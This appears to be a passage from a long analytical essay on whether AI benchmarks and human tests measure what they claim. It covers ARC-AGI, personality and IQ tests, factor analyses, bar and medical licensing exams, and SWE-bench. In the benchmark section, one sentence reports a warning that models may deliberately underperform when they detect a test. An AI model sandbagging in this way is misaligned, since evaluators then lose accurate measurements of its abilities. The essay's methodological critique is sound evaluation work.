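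By July, that protection looked less secure. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 with its much smaller gain on Witness, a private set of similar puzzle games. Opus 5 listed the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below the older Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules less predictably. These results are consistent with training on similar games, as the creator of Witness suggests, but one private benchmark can't establish what Anthropic did. ARC Prize attributed the ARC-AGI-3 gain to better reasoning, and both explanations could be right.

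### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The low scores in March were weaker evidence of inability than they seemed, since changes to memory alone later tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. But memory can't explain the whole rise, because the best score in the standard harness also rose from 0.5% to about 80% by the end of the year.

The systems can now learn unfamiliar games by playing them, which they couldn't reliably do in the spring. In the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline excludes people who never finished a level, which makes the comparison harder for the model. The games were private, and the model had to discover each one's rules and goal during play, so stored solutions are unlikely to explain its success. In games of this kind, it learns at least as efficiently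 as people do.

Chollet's definition also accounts for the knowledge and practice a system brings to the test. A person may take the test having played a few video games, but OpenAI hasn't said how many similar games Astra was trained on. If there were many, Astra's efficiency within each game comes partly from that practice. The 100% score can't settle this, because a system that learns quickly in general and one that has practised learning grid games would both reach it.

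ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules, closed goals and a narrow format. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If the same models do well on ARC-AGI-4's first private tasks, before any developer has seen the format, that would be better evidence of general learning than another perfect score on the games.

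## Intelligence and personality tests

Unlike the number of moves a player needs to finish an ARC game, a score on a personality questionnaire means very little until we know how other people answered. An average of 3.4 for extraversion, on a scale from 1 to 5, is high in a group that averages 2.9 and low in one that averages 3.9. IQ scores are also relative. Test makers convert raw scores so that a reference group averages 100 and about two thirds of its members fall between 85 and 115.

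### How a test gets its meaning

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025; revised May 2026) describes how psychologists build a test, using a Big Five questionnaire as the example. The Big Five is a theory that describes personality with five traits: open-mindedness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists write items that should reflect each trait in a defined population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and give them to a sample of that population. They then use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain why people's answers to some items rise and fall together. If an item doesn't follow the trait it was written for, they replace it and test again. They score individuals and use the scores to predict behaviour only after these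 steps.

A simple version of the statistical model behind this is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where Xᵢ is a person's score on item i, ξ is their level of the trait, and εᵢ is noise. The loading λᵢ shows how strongly the score depends on the trait, and the intercept αᵢ is the expected score when the trait is at zero. Psychologists estimate α and λ from the sample, so the estimates may be wrong for anyone outside the population it came from.

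Suppose an item has an intercept of 1 and a loading of 0.5 in people, so someone with a trait level of 4 will score 3 on average. If the same item has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0 in language models, every model will also score 3 on average, whatever its trait level and even if it has no such trait. The models' scores therefore contain no information about the trait.

Measurement invariance rules this out. It means that people or systems with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to:

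F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every trait level y and group g, where F is the distribution of scores. Once we know someone's trait level, learning their group shouldn't change what we expect them to score. The groups can still differ in how much of the trait they have. A vocabulary test full of cricket terms would fail this condition, because an American would score lower than an Indian with an equally large vocabulary. Psychologists also use weaker conditions, such as metric invariance, which requires only the loadings to be equal.

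In some intelligence tests, people repeat a list of digits backwards. Their scores depend on how many digits they can hold in mind. A language model has access to the digits in its input while it writes the answer, so its score probably depends on something else.

### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue that reading a model's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait is an error unless the test has been revalidated for models. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

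Some researchers are particularly critical of studies that find a model's average personality scores to be close to the human average. Questionnaires usually include reverse-scored items, such as "tends to be quiet" alongside "is talkative" for extraversion. On a five-point scale, an answer of 4 to a reverse-scored item counts as 6 − 4 = 2. If half the items are reverse-scored, answering 4 to everything therefore gives an average of 3. Any other constant answer c gives the same result, because c and 6 − c always average 3. In one human sample, the averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A model can therefore score close to the human averages by repeating one answer regardless of what the items say, and some models trained to follow instructions do tend to repeat one answer.

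Comparing loadings is a better test, since a test taker who ignores the items won't reproduce the human pattern. One item asks whether the test taker "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Among 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire 100 times to a 2023 version of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6% of the variation. The item was almost as strongly related to neuroticism (0.24).

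A weakness of the comparison is that the human loading describes differences between 470 people, while GPT-4's describes differences between 100 runs of one model, which come from random choices of words. One person who took the test 100 times might not show the Big Five pattern either. As Borsboom and colleagues pointed out, a trait that explains why people differ needn't explain how any one person answers. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to leave those out. They accept that treating one model as a population is disputable.

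Another approach is to tell a model to answer as many different characters. Sühr's team found no measurement invariance that way either. But *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2023 study by Serapio-García and others that used this method and judged a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. Even a perfect match with the human pattern of answers would be ambiguous. Human text is full of inventive people who are also curious, so a model that plays characters well will give answers that correlate as people's do. Those answers are little evidence of how the model behaves when it isn't playing a character. Measurement invariance is necessary for comparing people with models, but it isn't enough to show that both have the trait.

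The objection is stronger for personality tests than for intelligence tests. A model that finds the right answer to a reasoning puzzle has solved it, whatever the factor loadings are. But the model's IQ score lacks the further meaning that a person's score has, such as how well they will probably do at other mental work. Personality tests have no right answers, so a score means almost nothing without a connection to behaviour.

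### Test scores and behaviour

Jung and colleagues checked the connection directly. They gave 17 models, the newest of them from 2025, established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, and compared the scores with what the models did in ordinary tasks:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters, and the researchers counted stereotypical words in the letters for men and women.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race. The researchers measured whether white users got better-off areas.
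- For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice supported.

The questionnaire scores correlated with each other roughly as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. But the scores correlated only weakly, or even negatively, with behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score, yet its letters for women were full of phrases such as "warm and generous spirit", language that can hurt a candidate for a senior job. Larger models in the same family tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but show more racial bias in their housing advice.

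Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about women or Black people trigger safety training but a request for a reference letter doesn't. This seems likely, because a developer can easily train a model to disagree with statements like "Women are too easily offended". All such statements resemble one another, which would also explain why the questionnaire scores agree.

The results show the risk of validating a test only by comparing it with other tests. Cronbach and Meehl's network of laws has to connect to observable behaviour somewhere, and here the tests related to each other as expected but not to behaviour.

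However, seventeen models is a small sample. At that size, a correlation of 0.47 just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a moderate correlation with behaviour could appear weak. The tasks may also be poor measures of the traits, since the researchers used only one for each. The questionnaire answers were sometimes too unstable to predict much. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

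### One general factor, or one big difference in size

Early in the twentieth century, psychologists noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis can summarise this pattern as a general factor, usually called g. Researchers have looked for something similar in language models by treating each model as one test-taker.

Kearns reviews two such studies in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Burnell and others analysed 29 models in 2023, and Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 in 2024. Kearns then repeated the analysis with 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic problems. In all three studies, models that did well on one task usually did well on the others.

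| Study | Models | Average correlation between tasks | Variation explained by the largest factor | Share of that factor explained by model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and others | 29 | 0.56 | 33% of shared variation | 49% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 0.73 | 66% of all variation | 25% |
| Kearns, standard method | 4,395 | 0.64 | 72% of shared variation | 47% |

Ilić and Gignac named their factor "Artificial General Ability", but the last column suggests that a general factor may mostly reflect the mix of large and small models in the sample. Models range from under a billion parameters to hundreds of billions, and larger ones are better at nearly everything. People have no equivalent design setting that an engineer can increase.

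To separate the two, Kearns built a "structured capabilities model". It keeps the usual equation, in which hidden capabilities and noise produce the scores, but also lets model size influence the capabilities. It also transforms the scores, because percentages flatten out near chance and near 100%. The factor that had explained 72% of the shared variation disappeared, and three main factors replaced it, explaining 41%, 36% and 14%. The first is strongest on tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on tasks that require keeping track of many changes. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an artifact of model size.

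The thesis's results don't support that conclusion very well. When Kearns transformed the scores without accounting for size, the three main factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as when he accounted for it. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, rather than the allowance for size. The new factors can also correlate with one another. In people, the usual explanation for such correlations is a general factor, so one may still underlie the new factors.

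Removing the effect of model size from each task lowered the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns also tested how well different methods predict scores on a held-out task, using the weaker 80% of models to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. Size alone had an average error of 3.56, while capabilities estimated from the other tasks had an error of 1.47 with an existing method and 1.16 with Kearns's. The difference between the last two could easily be chance (p = 0.64), but both errors are much lower than with size alone, so the scores share something that size doesn't capture. That could be a general ability or the amount and quality of training data, which the analysis didn't include.

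Sühr and colleagues describe how this problem affects new benchmarks. Suppose researchers release a benchmark called "IntelliBench" and show that models with high scores on older intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. If the older benchmarks actually measure the computing power used in training, the agreement is evidence that IntelliBench measures computing power too.

### Looking inside the benchmarks

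Item response models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each test-taker, can show whether a benchmark mixes several attributes. With two abilities, a common version is

p(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b))

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ show how much the question depends on each, and b is its difficulty. A question with a large a₁ and an a₂ near zero separates models by the first ability only.

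*BenchMIRT*, released by the research institute Ai2 in September 2026, applies this method to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without any information about what the benchmarks were for, it found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named safety and general reasoning. BBQ, the social bias benchmark, belonged mostly with reasoning, which agrees with what Desai and colleagues found by another method.

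Scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and hacking, also depended more on reasoning than on safety, but models that reasoned better scored worse. A model gets a good score by failing to supply the knowledge, so weaker models look safer. A good score could come from caution or from ignorance, and the difference matters to a company choosing a model.

Ai2 got the same two dimensions each time it repeated the analysis, so they aren't an accident of one run. But they depend on the choice of benchmarks. Ten came from a safety collection and the other six measured general reasoning, and a more varied set might have produced more dimensions. The researchers also had to name the dimensions themselves, because the analysis doesn't identify what they represent. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports the same limit for HarmBench, a test of whether models comply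 with harmful requests. One dimension was too few to explain the scores, but the analysis didn't identify which constructs the others represent.

Desai and colleagues' comparison of 56 benchmarks is part of a body of work from Stanford and other universities that was due to be presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in San Francisco in October 2026, according to TecnoAndroid. Besides the overlap between reasoning and knowledge, the comparison found that reasoning benchmarks hardly form a group of their own. Estimating a separate ability for each benchmark in a pair improved predictions slightly more when both tested reasoning (0.016) than when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge (0.011), so reasoning benchmarks differed from each other at least as much as from knowledge benchmarks.

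The observed effect of scoring format came largely from benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. Test design also affected the bias results. Model rankings for gender bias and racial bias agreed more closely within one benchmark than rankings for gender bias did across benchmarks.

Item statistics can be useful without any claim about traits. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) used them to choose which questions to give each model, and got more valid and stable results on MMLU with a fiftieth of the questions. But using them requires assuming that the model is trying. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues warn that models may underperform on purpose when they detect a test. The scores would then depend on both the model's ability and whether it detected the test.

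### Grading models by a theory of human abilities

All these studies look for patterns in the models' scores. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and others, instead starts with a list of human abilities and scores models on each one. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of factor analyses of human test scores. There are ten, worth 10 points each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

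The list is useful in practice because it makes testers look at abilities that models are bad at, which benchmark makers might otherwise neglect. GPT-5 got full marks for two abilities and none for another, and a test of general knowledge alone would not have shown this. The list isn't complete, though. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten abilities with a version of the human theory that has 16, including smell, touch and movement. Leaving those out is reasonable for software, but it narrows what "versatility" means.

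The total score is harder to defend than the list of abilities. A system could score 90% without being able to store any new memories, which would make it useless for many jobs that an educated adult can do. In people, the broad abilities correlate, so a single total loses less information. GPT-5's ability scores range from 0 to 10, which suggests that this pattern doesn't carry over to it, and two models with the same total could have very different strengths and weaknesses.

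Ilić and Gignac tested the structure more directly. According to Kearns, they assigned benchmark tasks to abilities from the same human theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, and couldn't get a statistical model with those divisions to fit the scores acceptably. This is only weak evidence against applying the theory to language models, because the researchers matched existing tasks to abilities by their descriptions, and tests built for the purpose might have fitted better.

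### Whether to start from human theory

Freiesleben would still begin with the human theory. When a company says that its model reasons well, people understand "reasons" as they would for a person, and they expect the other abilities that usually go with reasoning. A definition taken from human psychology keeps the technical meaning close to this ordinary one. Freiesleben expects that the theory may need changing once there is enough data on models.

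Sühr and colleagues would rather drop the human traits and look for ways in which models actually differ. Human personality theory describes people, who have bodies and social lives, so traits such as anxiety may be meaningless for a model. Some useful traits of models may have no human counterpart.

Sühr and colleagues, much like Freiesleben, say that anyone who claims to measure "machine intelligence" must show that the scores relate to other things as intelligence does in people. They disagree with Freiesleben about whether researchers should keep making such claims without that evidence.

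Freiesleben's argument is convincing for abilities, because people will describe models in those terms anyway and the human theory makes predictions that can fail. Researchers should treat that theory as a hypothesis, and the results so far give them reason to doubt its structure even if they keep its list of abilities. For personality, Sühr's position is better supported. Models' answers to human questionnaires have mostly failed to reproduce the pattern found in people, and Jung's results suggest that the scores can indicate the opposite of how a model behaves. Developers should therefore test the behavior they care about directly, for example by having a model write reference letters and checking them for sexism.

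### Whether related models form a population

Every statistic in the last few sections depends on a sample of separate test-takers. Psychologists can draw people at random from a country, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be for language models. Sühr and colleagues note that the Open LLM Leaderboard, the source of Kearns's data, lists about 4,500 models, but many are modified copies of a few originals. Copies share most of their training and tend to make the same mistakes.

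A standard formula from survey research shows how much this can matter. If n models fall into families of m, and r is the correlation between members of a family, the sample is worth about

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent models. With invented figures of 4,400 models in families of 100 and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to 4,400 ÷ 80.2, or about 55. An analysis that treats them as 4,400 separate test-takers will report far more certainty than it should.

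Researchers have tried several remedies. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used 114 models, chosen so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. This removes near-copies, but it can also remove unrelated models with the same strengths and weaknesses, a similarity that a shared trait would produce. Desai and colleagues kept related models and calculated the uncertainty of the correlations by resampling whole model families. They also split their models at October 2024 and found similar results in the older and newer halves.

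Neither remedy makes the sample representative. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes much faster than a human population. A factor found in models from 2024 may reflect how models were trained that year. If every developer trains on mathematics and programming together, the two abilities will correlate across models even if neither helps the other.

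A population of related models can still support modest conclusions, such as that two benchmarks rank current models in nearly the same order, so a buyer needs only one of them. It can't show that language models in general have a trait called reasoning, or that one process inside each model produces its scores. Experiments on single models are better suited to that question. They don't require a sample of models, and they are much easier to run than similar experiments on people. A researcher can train a copy of a model on logic puzzles alone and test whether it also improves at legal argument and planning. If it does, the training has probably changed something general.

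## Licensing examinations in medicine and law

An examination board has a narrower job than a psychologist who studies intelligence. It must decide whether a candidate may treat patients or represent clients, and it can ask only a few hundred of the possible questions.

A few hundred questions can be enough to test a person's knowledge of a subject, because nobody can memorise the answer to every possible question. A candidate who gets most of a sample right probably knows most of the subject. The examination can also leave out skills such as examining an abdomen or calling for help in time, because candidates normally learn them during their training. Researchers have checked the link between examination and practice by comparing doctors' scores with their later professional success.

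A model's high score on new questions can also be good evidence that it knows the subject, but this knowledge does not guarantee the skills that the examination leaves untested. A model can learn the contents of a medical textbook without meeting a patient, so its ability to interview one needs a separate test. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, therefore see no compelling reason to assume that these examinations serve the same purpose for models as for people.

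### GPT-4's place among the candidates

The Uniform Bar Examination, which many American states use to license lawyers, has 200 multiple-choice questions and eight written tasks. Each half is worth 200 points, and the most common pass mark is 270 out of 400. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored about 298, in the top 10% of test-takers. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) repeats the claim and quotes the researchers behind the test, who called it "a watershed moment".

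The organisation that writes the bar examination doesn't publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the percentile reported for GPT-4 matches a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the February examination have already failed in July, and they score much lower than other candidates. Martínez estimated the percentile of the same GPT-4 score in other groups of candidates.

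| Comparison group | Whole examination | Multiple choice | Written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the passing score used here. GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-time candidates, so it beat 62 − 31 = 31 out of every 69 who passed, or 45%. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is its estimate for a score of 300. These estimates assume that scores are normally distributed. A percentile depends on the reference group, and here changing the group moved GPT-4 from the top tenth to just below the middle.

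The right comparison depends on the claim. Checking whether GPT-4 would have qualified requires only the pass mark. To claim that it beats most lawyers, one needs the comparison in the last row, and even that is unreliable because candidates gain nothing by scoring far above the pass mark and have little reason to try.

The score is also less certain than it looks. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result, but found that the original researchers had graded the written answers without an official rubric or training as bar examiners. If their grades were nine points too high, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the written half, though it would still pass the whole examination. The multiple-choice score also depended on the prompt, rising from 70.9% with a bare instruction to 79.5% with worked examples, or from the 48th to the 82nd percentile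 among people who passed. The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would almost certainly score higher. But Martínez also objects that the examination is a doubtful proxy for legal work even in people, and a higher score wouldn't change that. It covers general principles rather than the law of any one state, and practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. The written tasks are closer to what lawyers do, and GPT-4 did worse on them. Martínez adds that people sit the examination without books, while a model has been trained on so much text that it in effect has the books open. This makes the comparison with people unfair, but it matters less to a client, since lawyers can look things up at work.

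### Checking an examination against hospital records

An examination score has criterion validity if it predicts good work. To check this, researchers must compare scores with an outcome outside the examination, called the criterion. Medicine is a convenient field for this because hospitals keep detailed records of doctors' decisions.

Alaa and colleagues did this for MedQA. They took the correct answer to each question, such as a drug or a diagnosis, and searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten patients whose doctors had written that drug or diagnosis in their assessment and plan. Seven models then answered the MedQA questions and made the matching decisions from the real notes. The main measure was

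α = P(correct on the hospital case | correct on the matching MedQA question)

If MedQA perfectly predicted performance on the hospital cases, α would be close to 1, but the highest value was 0.56. Alaa and colleagues also observe that α is often not much higher than a model's accuracy on all the hospital cases. They conclude that a right answer on MedQA doesn't strongly predict a right decision in practice.

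However, accuracy on all the cases includes those whose MedQA questions the model got right, which makes the difference look smaller. A better comparison is with cases whose questions it got wrong. If M is accuracy on MedQA and R is accuracy on the hospital cases, that figure is

β = (R − Mα) ÷ (1 − M)

The last column of the table gives β, calculated from the published figures on the assumption that M and R cover the same questions.

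| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | After a right MedQA answer (α) | After a wrong MedQA answer (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

Four of the seven models were more than twice as likely to make the right decision about a patient when they had answered the matching MedQA question correctly. MedQA results therefore seem to be a better guide to which topics a particular model can handle than Alaa and colleagues suggest.

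MedQA is much worse at showing which model to choose. Llama 3 had the second-lowest MedQA score but did best on the hospital cases. Across the seven models, the correlation between MedQA and hospital-case scores is −0.06, or 0.18 without GPT-4, which often gave no answer to the real notes. Seven models are too few for a reliable correlation, but these results do not support a hospital choosing the model with the best MedQA score.

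Several things could explain the drop from MedQA to the hospital cases. MedQA gives the models a list of answers to choose from, unlike a hospital ward, and they did worse on MedQA as the number of options increased. Hospital notes also contain far more medical concepts than MedQA's short case descriptions, many of them irrelevant to the decision, and involve treatment more often. The criterion also has faults, since two patients on the same drug may have little else in common, and a doctor's plan isn't always the only good one. Some of the models' "wrong" decisions may therefore have been reasonable.

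Examination scores are even less useful for choosing between newer models. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination, and no two differed significantly. Scores this close can't predict which model will do better at other tasks.

Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run such checks on their own records and publish only the results, so no patient data has to leave the hospital. Benchmark makers would then compete to have their tests validated by as many hospitals as possible.

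### Removing the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested for reproduction by altering MedQA questions, much as other researchers had altered school mathematics problems. They replaced the correct option in 100 questions with "None of the other answers", then kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct.

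All six models did worse on the altered questions, even though the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. The two reasoning models lost the least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%, while Llama 3.3 fell from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, though the paper's text and table are inconsistent about how much each of them lost.

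Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons through a question should keep its score, because the medicine hasn't changed. But replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" changes what the candidate has to do. Examination questions often ask for the best option, which a candidate can find by comparing the options. To choose "None of the other answers", a candidate has to decide that every remaining option is wrong, which requires a judgement about how good an answer has to be that the original question didn't require. This may also be why 32 of the 100 questions dropped out, since the second-best option is sometimes acceptable once the best one is removed.

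Whether having to reject every listed option is an auxiliary demand depends on the construct. It is auxiliary for medical knowledge, because a model can correctly identify that a patient needs only reassurance and still tend to choose a listed option. For clinical judgement, it is partly what the test should measure, because patients don't arrive with a list that is certain to include the right diagnosis.

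Two controls would help separate these explanations. Researchers could ask the same 68 questions without answer options. If a model then gave the original answer, it would have known it, and its failure on the altered question would come from the format. They could also add "None of the other answers" as a wrong option to unaltered questions, to measure how readily each model chooses it. Bedi and colleagues ran neither control and did not test doctors on the altered questions, so nobody knows how many points a competent doctor would lose.

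The results are therefore good evidence that the original scores depended on the format, but weaker evidence about reasoning. Even Llama 3.3 chose the new option 43% of the time, which is hard to explain if it could only recall the old answers.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* compares models with doctors on a different test. On its questions, people and models are prone to give a familiar answer that doesn't fit the case. Models including o1, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek did poorly compared with doctors and were overconfident in their answers. Because doctors could handle the same questions, this is better evidence of a weakness in the models' reasoning, at least in the models of that time. As recently as November 2026, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues described models as strong on specialty examinations but weaker at complex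 medical reasoning (*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*).

### Members of the public with a model

Andrew Bean, who led the survey of 445 benchmarks, also led a randomised experiment on how much models help ordinary people. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice.

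Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action. Four others listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home. For most of them, this was an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
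|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | higher than people with a model | about the same as people with a model |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a model. If people with a model had succeeded 34.5% of the time, their odds would be 0.345 ÷ 0.655 = 0.53, and the control group's would be 0.93, a success rate of about 48%. The rate with a model was below 34.5%, so the control group's was somewhat below 48%, which is poor but clearly better than the result with a model.

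A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of participants' conversations with the models, compared with over 90% of cases when the models read the scenarios themselves. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, participants gave incomplete information at the start. Participants also left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models made mistakes too. When two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

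Bean and colleagues also tested whether MedQA could have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios and found that the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well the people using them did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

The experiment tested a different construct from MedQA, so its result doesn't show that MedQA fails to measure medical knowledge. In an examination, the model receives a complete description, selected by someone who knows what matters, and is marked on its own answer. In the experiment, a person chose what to tell the model and which of its suggestions to believe, and the person's decision was marked. Success therefore also depended on the model asking for missing details and explaining its answer clearly, which doctors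 normally learn to do with patients. A company that offers a model to the public is making a claim about this second construct, and an examination score gives that claim little support.

Medical training doesn't entirely remove the problem. In an earlier study that Bean and colleagues cite, doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

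The experiment ran in autumn 2024 with models that didn't reason at length before answering, and newer models may be better at asking questions. The participants were also acting out a written case. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a script contains, but may be too frightened to describe it well.

### Cases that unfold step by step

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that tests one of the skills examinations leave out, using a system called MAI-DxO. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* describes how the system starts with only the patient's first complaint, then chooses questions to ask and tests to order. A second program, the gatekeeper, answers from the case record. MAI-DxO is a harness in which several copies of a language model play different doctors, who question one another's conclusions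 before agreeing on a diagnosis.

On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time and generalist doctors 36.1%. On 325 more typical cases from an emergency department, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. The doctors could consult reference materials. The tests MAI-DxO ordered would have cost a third to a half as much as those the doctors ordered.

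The comparison group matters here too. Specialists or whole teams would normally handle the journal's cases, but the study included neither, as Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* points out. The first version of the study, from 2025, tested 21 doctors, who worked without books, search engines or colleagues and scored 19.9%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Microsoft could then describe its system as four times as accurate as doctors, compared with a little over twice as accurate in the new study.

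Most of the ability comes from the underlying models. GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, solved 78.9% of the journal's cases, and the harness added about four points. The harness raised the newer GPT-5.5's score from 72% to almost 87%, but made little difference to either model on the emergency cases.

The journal publishes its cases with their solutions, so contamination could have raised the first score. Contamination is less likely to have raised the second, because the emergency records come from a database that researchers need permission to use. The system did almost as well on those records, so its first score probably didn't come only from recall of published cases.

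These results are much better evidence of diagnostic ability than a MedQA score, because the system must reach a diagnosis without answer options and ask the right questions to get the information it needs. The results also count against the idea that models can answer only after someone else has selected the relevant facts.

But the gatekeeper answers from a record compiled by clinicians, whereas a real patient may forget when the pain started or leave out an embarrassing symptom. The system also doesn't have to notice that someone looks ill. The doctors' score of 46.8% on fairly ordinary cases suggests that the simulation takes away things they rely on at work, such as seeing the patient and talking to colleagues. Some of the gap may therefore come from the format rather than from the doctors being worse at diagnosis.

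Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on each scenario had no relationship to real people's scores. Microsoft's gatekeeper supplies facts and doesn't make decisions, so the same error needn't affect Microsoft's results. Still, nobody can assume that a simulation predicts what happens with patients without comparing the two.

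Researchers have begun to make such comparisons. Inc. Russia reports that Google and the Beth Israel medical centre tested Google's AMIE system in real urgent-care visits while doctors watched live, and published the results in *The Lancet* in October 2026. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel on a study in which patients receive their usual care while MAI-DxO makes its own recommendations. The researchers will compare these recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

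This will be closer to the evidence that criterion validity requires, but doctors' decisions are an awkward criterion for a system that may diagnose better than they do. When MAI-DxO is right and the doctor is wrong, the comparison will show only that they disagreed. To find out who was right, the researchers will have to follow the patients long enough to establish the correct diagnosis.

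## Software tasks taken from human work

Open-source software projects publish the problems that users report, the changes that fixed them and the tests that check those changes. Researchers can therefore build a benchmark from real work, so they don't need to argue that an exam resembles the job. This is harder in medicine, where hospital records are private and it can take years to find out whether a doctor's decision was right.

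### From a reported problem to a test item

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its items from 12 projects written in the programming language Python. Each item began as an issue, which is a user's report of a fault or request for a feature. A contributor then proposed a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers accepted it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how this history becomes a test:

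1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix.
2. It changes the code to solve the issue, without seeing the tests.
3. The testers run two sets of tests on the result. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is solved. The other set passed before the fix and should still pass, to make sure that the change hasn't broken anything else.
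4. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

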